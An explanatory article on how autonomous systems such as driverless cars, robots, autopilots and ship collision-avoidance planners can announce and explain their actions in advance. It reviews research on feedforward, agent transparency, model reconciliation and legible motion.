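# Announcing What an Autonomous System Will Do Before It Does It

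## What does it mean to explain an action before it happens?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or an aircraft's autopilot, that chooses some of its own actions. People inside or near such a machine often need to know what it is about to do. Designers can tell them through a screen, a light, a voice or a line projected on the ground, and researchers in human factors and robotics study whether this helps. An *advance explanation* is information about an action, with or without the reason for it, that people receive before the action begins. An *after-the-fact explanation* is one they receive after the action, whether or not anyone asked for it.

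A driverless car with one passenger is approaching a crosswalk, and a parked van hides a pedestrian who is walking towards the crosswalk. The car's roof sensors detect her over the top of the van, but the passenger cannot see her. If the car gives no message, the passenger feels it brake, looks for a cause and sees an empty road. If a screen shows the car's planned path ending at the crosswalk, he can predict the stop, but for all he knows the car has a fault. If the screen also marks the pedestrian behind the van, he knows before the car slows that it will stop and why. If the screen stays blank and a recorded message mentions a pedestrian only after the stop, he gets the same reason too late to help him brace, and he may already have begun to doubt the car.

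A person can predict an action without knowing the reason for it, or the reverse. A turn signal lets other drivers predict a turn but doesn't show why the car is turning. The words "Obstacle ahead" give a reason, but a listener still has to work out whether the car will brake or steer around the obstacle. A *what message* names the coming action ("Car is braking"), and a *why message* names its cause ("Obstacle ahead").

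One display can sometimes show both what a car will do and why. Engineers use the word *belief* for a machine's stored estimate of its surroundings, so marking the pedestrian on the screen shows the passenger one of the car's beliefs. He can then predict the stop because he already knows that cars stop for people on crosswalks. If the screen marks a parked lorry, he cannot tell whether the car will wait behind it or go round, because he knows no similar rule for lorries. Showing the reason also helps the passenger revise his prediction when the situation changes. If the pedestrian turns back, a passenger who saw her marked will expect the car to carry on, while one who saw only the car's planned path has no grounds for changing his guess.

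An announcement is *faithful* when it reports the beliefs and plan that will actually produce the behaviour. A reason can be plausible without being faithful. If a car's screen marks every object it detects, for example, the passenger has to guess which one matters, and might pick a plausible one when the car is really stopping for a red light.

Much of the literature does not separate predicting what a machine will do from explaining why. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters and found closely related definitions under many names, including transparency, expressivity, understandability and predictability. Their own definition also combines the two questions, covering information from which an observer can infer "how/why" the machine behaves as it does.

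### Where the intended action exists

An autonomous system can announce an action in advance only if it plans the action before carrying it out, as most driverless cars do. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, says that software in its cars identifies surrounding objects using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The software then predicts the many paths each object might take, and the car plans its speed, lane and steering.

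The stored estimate can include things that no sensor currently detects. In an example from Waymo (2021), another car disappears behind a slow truck, and before merging, the system keeps track of the possibility that the car is still there. In the same account, the vehicle slows for a blind curve because its sensors cannot see around it. The second case is awkward for a designer because the vehicle slows for lack of information, and there is no object to mark on the screen.

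The *planner* is the part of the system that chooses the next actions or path. Autoware is an open-source driving system, and according to its public document *Planning component design*, its planner produces a trajectory, which is a series of positions, speeds and accelerations. The trajectory usually covers the next 10 seconds at intervals of a tenth of a second. A separate control component then makes the vehicle follow it. So for some seconds, the trajectory includes the stop at the crosswalk, as points whose speeds fall to zero, while the car is still travelling at its normal speed. This stop is the *intended action*, which is the next action or path that the planner has selected but the system has not yet carried out.

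Autoware also publishes reasons. Its *Planning factors* documents an interface through which other software can show the vehicle's plans to passengers, operators and people nearby. For a planned stop, the interface gives a type such as "crosswalk", the stopping position, the distance to it and a status, which is "approaching" until the vehicle arrives and "stopped" afterwards. Turns and lane changes have similar entries. A designer could build the third version of the pedestrian example largely from this material.

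An early announcement of where a lane change will begin may need correcting, because the planned start can move forward while the vehicle drives. The interface defines a label for slowing down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but no module in Autoware 2.0 sends it. The module that does the slowing reports the reason as "unknown".

In newer planners, the reasons for an action are harder to recover than the planned path. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* allows "end-to-end" planners, neural networks that can go from raw sensor data to a trajectory without a separate stage that identifies objects. The controller still needs a trajectory to follow, so the path can still be displayed. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a later step on the project's roadmap, a single network with no explicit detection of traffic lights or lanes. Any information such a network has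 about a red light is implicit in its internal numbers. To mark the pedestrian faithfully, a designer would first need another way to find out whether the network had responded to her.

### Feedforward and feedback

Interaction designers use the term *feedforward* for information that comes before an action. Djajadiningrat and colleagues introduced it to their field in 2002, and Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues (2013) traced how later writers used it in *Crossing the Bridge over Norman's Gulf of Execution*. In the original definition, feedforward indicates what the result of an action will be before the user acts, as the label on a button does, while *feedback* shows during or after the action that the product is responding.

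That definition concerns the user's own action. Someone who reads the label can decide not to press the button. A passenger in a driverless car makes no such choice because the car is acting, so feedforward there means information about what the car will do. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) applied the word to cars in this sense in *Why did my car just do that?*, which reports an experiment on spoken braking messages. They called the message stating the car's action a "how" message.

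The term "feedforward" has no fully settled meaning. Vermeulen and colleagues found that some writers count it as a kind of feedback, and control engineers use it for something else again. It is most useful to distinguish the two by timing. The message "Car is braking" is feedforward if it comes before the brakes engage and feedback if it comes while they are working. A movement can be both. In what roboticists call legible motion, the first part of a robot's reach shows where the rest is going.

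In his doctoral thesis, Vermeulen assigned a technique to each stage of an interaction: feedforward before an action, slowed-down feedback during it, and "why" questions after it. "Why" questions have a history in aviation.

### Automation surprise in the cockpit

When airlines adopted highly automated flight decks, researchers began to collect the questions that pilots asked about them. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists several, extending earlier work by Earl Wiener: "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "Why did it do this?" The paper calls the situations behind such questions *automation surprises*, citing the handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). In an automation surprise, an automated system does something its user did not expect, or unexpectedly fails to act.

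The surprise starts to build before anyone notices, when a pilot enters a setting that would be right in a different mode or the system changes mode on its own. From then on, the autopilot will do something other than what the crew expects. The displays contain the relevant data, but Woods and Sarter found that crews generally caught the mismatch only when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover.

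A "why" question often points to a broken expectation. Pilots don't ask why the aircraft levelled off at the altitude they had selected. Some why questions come from curiosity, and a passenger on a first ride may ask about everything. But in the cockpit, the question usually came from someone who had expected something else. If the crew had known what the autopilot would do next, they could have questioned it before it acted.

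Woods and Sarter drew on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, so their account is strong on how surprises arise but doesn't estimate how often. They judged the danger greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. (Their "feedback" includes what interaction designers would call feedforward.) They wanted displays that "reveal what should happen next and when", and their model was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's horizontal route ahead. They also warned that displaying data to a pilot doesn't ensure that it is easy to notice. The small mode labels on the main flight display were always available, but one pilot complained that changes could go unnoticed unless you stared at the labels.

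### What the person knows and what the machine shows

Mica Endsley's 1995 description of *situation awareness* provides the standard vocabulary for what the crew lacked. She described it as knowledge of the state of a changing environment, with three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The surprised crew could read the mode label but did not understand it, so they failed to project the flight path.

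*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, uses these levels to set out what a machine's display should contain. An "agent" here is any system that acts with some independence. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

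In the pedestrian example, the path that ends at the crosswalk is level 1 and the marked pedestrian is level 2. An estimate of how long the car will wait, with some indication of how certain that estimate is, would be level 3. Chen's levels describe what a display shows and are easy to confuse with Endsley's, which describe what a person knows. A drawn path, for example, is at Chen's level 1 but directly supports projection, Endsley's level 3. Chen and colleagues also dropped the idea that each level builds on the one below. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

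### Who can act on the announcement

How a person can use an announcement depends on how much of the driving the machine does. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). According to the accompanying chart, the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly up to level 2 and steer or brake as needed. At level 3, that person must drive when the system requests it. At levels 4 and 5, the system will not require anyone to take over, although level 4 works only under limited conditions. A level 2 driver who learns that the car is about to brake can judge whether it should and overrule it if necessary. The same message mostly helps a level 4 passenger understand the car's behavior and feel comfortable, so results from one setting may not apply to the other.

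A person supervising an autonomous system must decide when to rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides this decision when the system is too complex to understand completely. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which matches the system's reliability in the current situation. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, write that drivers who trust the automation too little keep control when it would have driven more safely, while those who trust it too much endanger themselves and other road users.

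Chen and colleagues said explicitly that they did not expect better transparency to raise trust. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less. However, the later review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports evidence that showing an agent's uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable system, apparently because operators come to trust that the agent can flag its own limits. A good display could therefore raise or lower trust ratings.

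### How experiments measure understanding

Experiments on announcements use four main kinds of measure. Researchers can stop a video or simulation, ask people what the machine will do next and count the correct predictions. They can also time how early people predict correctly, record behaviour such as whether a driver brakes or a pedestrian steps off the kerb, or use questionnaires to collect ratings of trust, comfort or perceived understanding. Each measure can mislead. Counts of correct predictions need a comparison group that received no message, because someone who always guesses that a car will keep going will be right most of the time. Behaviour and ratings can also disagree, as Koo and colleagues found when the message that produced the safest driving also left drivers feeling worst.

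Trust ratings are the easiest measure to read too much into. Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound. An operator who accepts all 100 makes 80 correct decisions and would probably report high trust. Another operator accepts 76 of the sound proposals and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones. She makes 91 correct decisions but may well report less trust, because she has noticed bad proposals. A display that led her to accept every proposal would probably raise her trust rating, even though she would make 11 fewer correct decisions.

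A 2017 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, described in the 2018 review, measured comprehension, prediction, and trust separately. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each person used four displays. The first showed the robot's current state and goal, and the next three successively added its main reason for acting, its projected outcomes, and its uncertainty. Adding projected outcomes helped participants understand the robot's reasoning and predict its future state. The gain in prediction came partly from reading the forecast on the screen. The gain in comprehension is more interesting because the displays with and without projected outcomes gave the same reason. Trust ratings were also highest with projected outcomes. Adding uncertainty did not further improve comprehension or prediction, and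 trust fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

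## How can a system tell which of its coming actions need explaining?

If a car explained every small steering correction, its passenger could easily miss the few messages they needed. A system can instead compare its plan with what the person expects and explain the steps where the two differ. Pilots' "why" questions usually came from broken expectations, and *Empathy in Explanation* (2025), a psychology paper, similarly models questioners in general as people who have met an event that was very improbable given their own understanding of the situation. A system with a copy of that understanding could find the improbable events in its plan and explain them before anyone asked. No system has such a copy, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

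### Rules of thumb about surprise

Researchers building autonomous agents at the research institute SRI International sometimes saw an agent suddenly turn away from its destination. They usually suspected a fault, then found that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, argue that an agent should explain such a turn before making it. A firefighting drone might warn its supervisor that it is about to divert to a fast-growing fire. The warning spares her a surprise and lets her send a different drone.

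The researchers wanted to predict surprise without modelling each person, so they listed what any sensible teammate would expect of an agent that shares the team's objectives. They called these expectations "norms" and derived seven triggers for unprompted explanation from them.

| Trigger | What the person expects | What the agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from past behaviour | The same action as in similar situations before | Its logs of earlier actions |
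| Unusual situation | Normal operation | Whether the conditions behind the action are rare |
| Limits of human knowledge | A decision based on what the person also knows | Whether the decision used data the person lacks |
| Violated preference | Obedience to stated preferences | Whether the plan breaks one |
| Equivalent options | The "obvious" option | Whether a different action has a similar outcome |
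| Change of plan | The same direction and target as before | Whether either has changed significantly |
| Indirect route | Movement towards the goal | Whether it seems to be heading somewhere else, or nowhere |

The trigger also helps determine what the message should contain. If a drone diverts to a newly detected group of people, Gervasio and colleagues think that naming the new target may be enough. If it visits two known groups in a different order, the supervisor also needs the reason, such as a fire near one group growing faster than expected.

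Most of these checks use data the agent already has, but the check for limits of human knowledge requires data on what the person has seen. The norms could also produce too many messages. A delivery robot in a street grid nearly always has another route of about the same length, so the trigger for equivalent options could fire at every corner.

The supporting evidence is a mid-2017 pilot with four people, who studied snapshots of a fictional drone mission and could ask about the drones' behaviour. In one condition they also received pop-up explanations of some decisions in advance. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one singled out those about counterintuitive decisions or big changes. The researchers reported these opinions but no count of correct predictions, and a pilot this small cannot show which of the seven triggers are worth having.

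### Marking the surprising steps in a robot's plan

A user asks a kitchen robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so she expects it to go there first. Instead, it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) uses this example to introduce two algorithms, one for deciding when to explain and one for deciding what to say.

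A belief-desire-intention robot stores its beliefs about the world, its goals (the "desires") and the plans it has committed to (the "intentions"). A programmer gives it a library of plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, context conditions that must hold, and a list of steps, some of which may be smaller plans. When a trigger occurs and the robot's beliefs satisfy the conditions, the robot adopts the plan. According to a 2021 review by Sado, Loo and colleagues, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, such robots typically keep a log of past beliefs, goals and actions, and draw explanations from it on request. Wang and colleagues instead had the robot produce explanations when it adopts a plan, before it carries out the steps.

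For each action, their first algorithm keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow it. The list for opening a door, for example, includes going through it. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks whether each step after the first is on the previous step's list. If a step is missing, the algorithm marks it for explanation and adds it to the list, so the same pair will not trigger another explanation. If the lists start empty, the robot explains every new pair once. A designer can add common pairs beforehand and keep separate lists for each user, since someone who asked the robot to clean the kitchen expects it there, but a housemate may not.

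Before a marked action runs, the second algorithm gathers the context conditions of the current plan and of the larger plans that contain it. In the kitchen, the important condition is that the dishwasher door is closed. The algorithm then searches forward from the marked action for the first step that will change one of these conditions, which here is opening the door. It returns the conditions and the steps up to that point, enough for a message such as "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it." If no later step changes a condition, it returns all the remaining steps. The message gives a true but partial explanation, because the robot used the same conditions to select the plan.

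It may still not answer the user's question. She can accept that the door is closed and still wonder why the robot didn't fetch the cups first. One sample explanation in the researchers' questionnaire gives the reason, which is that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding things. The second algorithm would include this fact only if a programmer had written it into a context condition.

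The first algorithm has gaps too. As published, it compares steps only within one plan, so it never checks the first step against what the robot did before. If the plan starts with driving to the dishwasher, the most surprising action in the example goes unmarked. The algorithm also updates the list when it marks a step, before the robot has said anything. If the robot then abandons the plan, it will treat the step as familiar to a user who has never seen or heard of it.

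Wang and colleagues based the design on an online survey of 33 people from academic institutions. Participants read about household tasks in which a robot did something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Someone with a 50% chance of wanting one at a given level of surprise would have about a 77% chance at the next level. The researchers pooled 120 answers and reported no adjustment for multiple answers from the same person, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

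| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key factors plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action itself | 1.53 |

Participants rated short reasons higher than long ones. The low score for naming the action is weaker evidence about advance explanation, because participants had already read what the robot did, whereas the same words before the action would have told them something new. The survey also measured perceived usefulness, and participants did not have to predict what the robot would do next. The researchers later built both algorithms into a simulated household robot, using a fixed list of expected behaviours, but did not test the result with users.

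The method needs conditions that a programmer wrote down, and learned driving functions often have none. For these, Grundt, Saxena and colleagues use explanation models that engineers develop at design time (*Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour*, 2025). Such a separate model could correctly predict that a car will brake without reflecting how the driving function made that decision.

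### Acting as expected or correcting the expectation

A list of familiar pairs cannot represent why a person expects a whole route, so Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University gives the robot a second planning model. The robot's own model contains the current state of the world, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs, while the second contains what the person believes about these things. The robot can run a planner on the second model to find the plan the person would consider best, then compare it with its own.

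If the plans differ, the robot can change its behaviour to suit the person, which the group calls *explicable planning*. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) score a plan as more explicable the closer it is to the nearest plan that the person expects. The distance can be a difference in cost or in the actions used.

The robot can also keep its plan and change what the person expects. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat an explanation as *model reconciliation*, a set of corrections to the person's model that make the robot's plan the best one in that model too. The robot doesn't need to correct every error. If the person is wrong about ten corridors and only two affect the choice of route, the robot can correct just those two.

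Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches. Their method considers plans that the robot can carry out, together with corrections that would make each plan the cheapest in the person's updated model. Among these it chooses the plan with the lowest value of

*number of corrections + α × (cost of this plan − cost of the robot's cheapest plan)*

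The designer sets α, the weight given to the robot's extra effort relative to one more correction. When α is zero, the robot takes whichever plan needs the least explaining, regardless of effort. When α is high enough, the robot always takes the plan that requires the least effort and gives the smallest explanation that justifies it.

Suppose a supervisor follows a search robot on a map of a damaged building. She expects it to use a corridor and doesn't know that rubble blocks the way. Clearing the rubble and driving through would take 14 minutes, and a detour would take 10. Her map shows only the route, so if the robot clears the corridor, she sees what she expected and needs no message. If it takes the detour, it has to tell her about the rubble. The robot should therefore take the detour if the message adds less than 4 minutes, and clear the rubble if it adds more.

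The formula gives the same answer. The detour scores 1, for one correction and no extra effort, and the corridor scores 4α, so the detour has the lower score when α is above one quarter. One correction counts as much as 1/α units of the robot's effort.

The example assumes that the supervisor can't see the robot clearing rubble. If she could, that would puzzle her too, so both routes would need the message and the detour would always be better. The example also assumes that she knows the detour is open. If her map shows a wall there that has since collapsed, the robot must send two corrections, and the detour is better only if their combined cost is less than 4. Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated a similar case with a real robot. Its lowest-cost route used passages opened by the collapse and needed three corrections. A route that involved clearing rubble needed only one, to tell the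 supervisor that the path she expected was impassable, which she had to learn in either case.

The 2024 book adds a penalty for leaving the person puzzled, so a robot can leave a small surprise unexplained when a message would carry a larger penalty. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) treated messages as actions that the planner schedules alongside movements. In their simulated search task, an ordinary movement carried a penalty of 10. When the penalty for a message was 1, the planner chose the robot's best route and put two messages before the first movement. When it was 100, the planner chose a worse route through a door and sent only one message. The supervisor believed that the door was locked, but the robot could correct that belief by opening it in her view.

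The 2017 work on balancing also included a study in which 27 people judged whether routes on a map were the best available. Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, compared with 8.5 and one correction for compromise plans, and 16 and no corrections for fully explicable plans.

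Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, as the theory predicts. But they still asked about a third of the time, even though the plan was the best one on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to scoring that rewarded caution and to the effort it takes imperfect planners to check a route. The result is a problem for the theory because the researchers had drawn the maps and knew exactly what participants had been told. Even with that knowledge, they could not reliably predict whether a participant would want an explanation.

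### Guessing what the person believes

Outside a laboratory, the robot also has to guess the supervisor's map. All the methods share this weakness, since a norm, a list of familiar pairs and a full mental model are each a guess about one particular person. In the rubble example, suppose a message carries a penalty of 5, so the robot clears the corridor instead, for an extra penalty of 4. If the supervisor has already seen the rubble on a camera, she expects the detour, so the robot takes on the extra penalty only to surprise her. If the robot wrongly assumes she knows about the rubble, it takes the detour without sending a message and she suspects a fault.

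Expectations also change while the person watches. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gives the example of a heat-sensitive robot collecting valuables from a burning building. At first the supervisor expects the robot to take the shortest route. After it detours around a corridor near the fire, she will probably guess why and expect it to avoid the fire again. A system that still relied on her original expectations would explain the next detour unnecessarily.

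One remedy is for the robot to represent its uncertainty by listing the facts that the person may or may not know. With *k* such facts there are 2 to the power *k* possible models, so ten facts give 1,024. Sreedharan and colleagues describe explanations that work for every possible model, which tend to be long, and shorter ones that the robot reaches by asking the person what she knows. Both the questions and the extra length add to the message's cost, which in the rubble example only has to reach 4 before the robot would do better to clear the corridor.

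A robot might also use data from other people to predict how an explanation will affect a new user. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) does this by training a stand-in for the user's mental model in advance, which helps if new users resemble the people who supplied the training data. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) instead has the robot learn the user's mental model through dialogue, assuming that both sides are truthful and communicate perfectly.

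Even with the right model, the robot may choose the wrong correction. A 2020 survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, points out that several explanations can be equally short and that users value them differently. The trade-off formula counts corrections, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The most recent of these approaches does not assume that the system knows the person's model beforehand. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call that assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people with disabilities. When a user asks their robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair, why it can't grasp a "greenish cup", a language model compares the user's words with the robot's stored objects and actions to find the mismatch. The robot may have no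 record of that kind of object, may not have detected this one, may lack the skill, or may need some other condition to be met first.

The user can also correct the robot. If it reports that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can answer that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its record. In the planning theory, only the robot corrects the person, even though the robot may be the one that is wrong. But the exchange starts with the user's question, so the explanation comes after she has noticed a problem.

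### Comparing a ship's manoeuvre with an alternative

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* answers "Why A rather than B?", where A is the system's choice and B, called the *foil*, is the person's alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem, such as a requirement to do B. A system that explains an action before anyone asks has to guess the foil, but that is a smaller task than guessing everything the person believes.

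Jose, Madsen and colleagues tried this in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (April 2026) with a collision-avoidance system for ships. A human supervisor either approves the system's proposed manoeuvre or takes control. The planner tests a range of changes to the ship's speed and course and gives each a total penalty. The total has seven parts, including collision risk, compliance with the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and departure from the planned course. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total, follows it for five seconds and then calculates again.

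To explain a manoeuvre in advance, the system has to predict what its planner will decide. It simulates its ship and the surrounding vessels five seconds ahead, runs the planner on the predicted positions, and repeats. It stops when the planner first changes speed or course, or when the predictions reach too far ahead to be reliable. If it finds a change, it prepares an explanation for it.

The display compares the proposed manoeuvre with continuing along the original route, and with the best-scoring manoeuvre of a particular kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. For each comparison, the system finds the scoring criterion on which the proposed manoeuvre has the biggest advantage. It then puts a related measure that navigators use, such as the closest distance to another vessel, into a prepared sentence.

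Suppose a turn to starboard scores 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned course, while holding course scores 9 and 0. The system proposes the turn because its total is lower, 5 against 9, and gives the lower collision risk as the reason. It doesn't mention the 3 points for leaving the course, because the method considers only the parts on which the proposal does better. A supervisor who must accept or reject the manoeuvre therefore sees the main argument for it without any of the arguments against it.

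Four experienced deck officers each watched four simulated encounters on video, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the planner's manoeuvre. All four accepted it in the first two encounters, which each involved one other vessel. In the third, with two vessels approaching head-on, three officers declined because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. One officer declined in the fourth encounter. The planner could not negotiate with other ships, so comparing its candidate manoeuvres could not have addressed the officers' objection.

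The officers rated the explanations as useful and helpful for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for their decision, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the drawn path was enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times in complex encounters with several ships. Every trial included explanations, so the study can't show whether they improved decisions, and Jose and colleagues warn that novelty may have raised the ratings.

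The simulation also made forecasting easier because the system knew the other vessels' exact positions and those vessels travelled in straight lines. At sea, another ship might turn after the announcement and cause the planner to choose a different manoeuvre from the one it had just explained.

The researchers picked the alternative manoeuvres by hand, choosing ones that a seafarer would be likely to consider. One officer saw no need for alternatives that reduced speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Three of the four officers wanted to select the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system offer a first option that the supervisor could replace.

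## Can movement alone show what a robot will do?

A robot's movement can show what it is about to do. If its hand starts moving towards a table with two cups, someone watching can guess which cup it will pick up, and the guess gets easier as the hand approaches. Robotics researchers have tried to help people guess correctly sooner by changing the shape of the movement. This needs no screen, speaker or other extra hardware, and nobody has to learn what a light or a symbol means.

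### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often treated as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement.

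Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare robot motion to handwriting. People can write clearly when they make an effort, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl, so clear writing would be easier to read but more surprising.

Predictability and legibility conflict when the situation is ambiguous. If two cups stand close together, the direct routes to them are almost the same at first, so an observer can learn little from a direct reach about which cup is the goal. Swinging the hand out to the right soon rules out the left-hand cup, but it surprises anyone who knew the goal and expected a direct reach. If the cups are far apart, a direct reach is both predictable and legible, so the robot doesn't need to exaggerate its movement.

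### A model of the observer

To plan a legible movement, a robot needs a model of how people guess goals. Dragan and Srinivasa based theirs on the *principle of rational action*, the idea from psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, so a goal seems unlikely if the movement so far would be a roundabout way to reach it.

After the robot has moved from its start S to its current position Q, the model gives each candidate goal G the probability

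*P(G | S→Q) = P(G) × exp(−D(G)) / Z*

where D(G) is the extra cost of the whole trip if G is the goal:

*D(G) = C(S→Q) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)*

C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of any path from the current position to the goal, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost of any path from the start to the goal. P(G) is the probability the observer gave to the goal before the robot moved. exp(−D(G)) equals 1 when there is no extra cost and shrinks towards zero as the extra cost grows. Z is the sum of P(G) × exp(−D(G)) over all candidate goals, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

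Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and has two possible goals, (1, 4) on the right and (−1, 4) on the left. Its actual goal is the one on the right. The cost function is path length, and the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely. The robot can travel straight to the goal, or it can exaggerate by heading first to (1.5, 2) and then turning towards the goal.

| | Straight path, at (0.5, 2) | Exaggerated path, at (1.5, 2) |
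|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled so far | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Shortest distance left to the right-hand goal | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Shortest distance left to the left-hand goal | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| Extra distance if the goal is on the right | 0 | 0.44 |
| Extra distance if the goal is on the left | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Probability of the right-hand goal | 61% | 76% |

The exaggerated path is inefficient for reaching either goal, but much more so for the left one, so the observer becomes surer that the robot is heading right. The exaggeration makes the path about 11% longer, 4.56 units instead of 4.12.

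The *legibility score* averages the probability of the correct goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

*legibility = ∫ P(R | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t*

R is the robot's actual goal, t is the time since it started and T is the total duration. The weight f(t) is highest at the start and falls to zero at the end, because the goal is obvious by then. If the robot moves at a steady speed along each path in the example and both take the same total time, the straight path scores about 0.58 and the exaggerated one about 0.64.

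The planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise this score. This calculation produces the swing to the right, which animators would recognise as exaggeration, without anyone programming it. The score is still in use, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) applies the same time weighting and also uses path length as the cost function.

### Testing the model on observers

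The first experiment tested whether the two properties really differ for human observers. Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human actor, and each had a direct and an exaggerated version of the reach. Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well it matched on a scale from 1 to 7. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

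A correct guess scored more the earlier it came, and a wrong one scored zero. Exaggerated movements averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would average 2.5. Direct movements matched expectations better, by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of movement accounting for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

HERB's direct reach was no more predictable than its exaggerated one. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object for support. The model assumes that the robot knows what the observer counts as an efficient movement, but people don't agree on this for an unfamiliar machine. A robot has the same difficulty when it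 guesses what its supervisor believes about a map.

A robot can instead try to teach people what to expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, asked 25 people to pick out the robot HERB's real movement from three videos. They were right 62% of the time at first and 77% after watching examples and trying to learn from them, compared with 33% by chance. In a further experiment, familiarity made people more comfortable near the robot, and many then moved closer to it than was safe.

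The observer model is also flawed for planning because it never counts a wild detour as evidence that the robot is heading for none of the goals. The distance already travelled adds the same amount to D for every goal, so it cancels out. In the example above, driving first to (10, 2) would raise the probability of the right-hand goal to about 88%, even though the path would be 4.7 times as long as the direct one. A real observer would probably conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

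To prevent this, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited the path's cost and called the permitted range a "trust region". They tested seven versions of a dot's movement, from the direct path to one with a cost limit of 320, and had usable answers from 297 people, each of whom saw one version. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had predicted that it would eventually fall, but it did not fall significantly, because most people who saw the more extreme paths stopped the video early and never judged the strange middle part.

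In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then guessed where the dot was heading. They were more confident in the right answer with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. Those who saw the most extreme path were also much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. A moderate swerve therefore helps, but too large a swerve confuses people. The limit of 40 applies only to this scene, and the researchers did not say how a robot should choose the limit elsewhere.

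### Working alongside the robot

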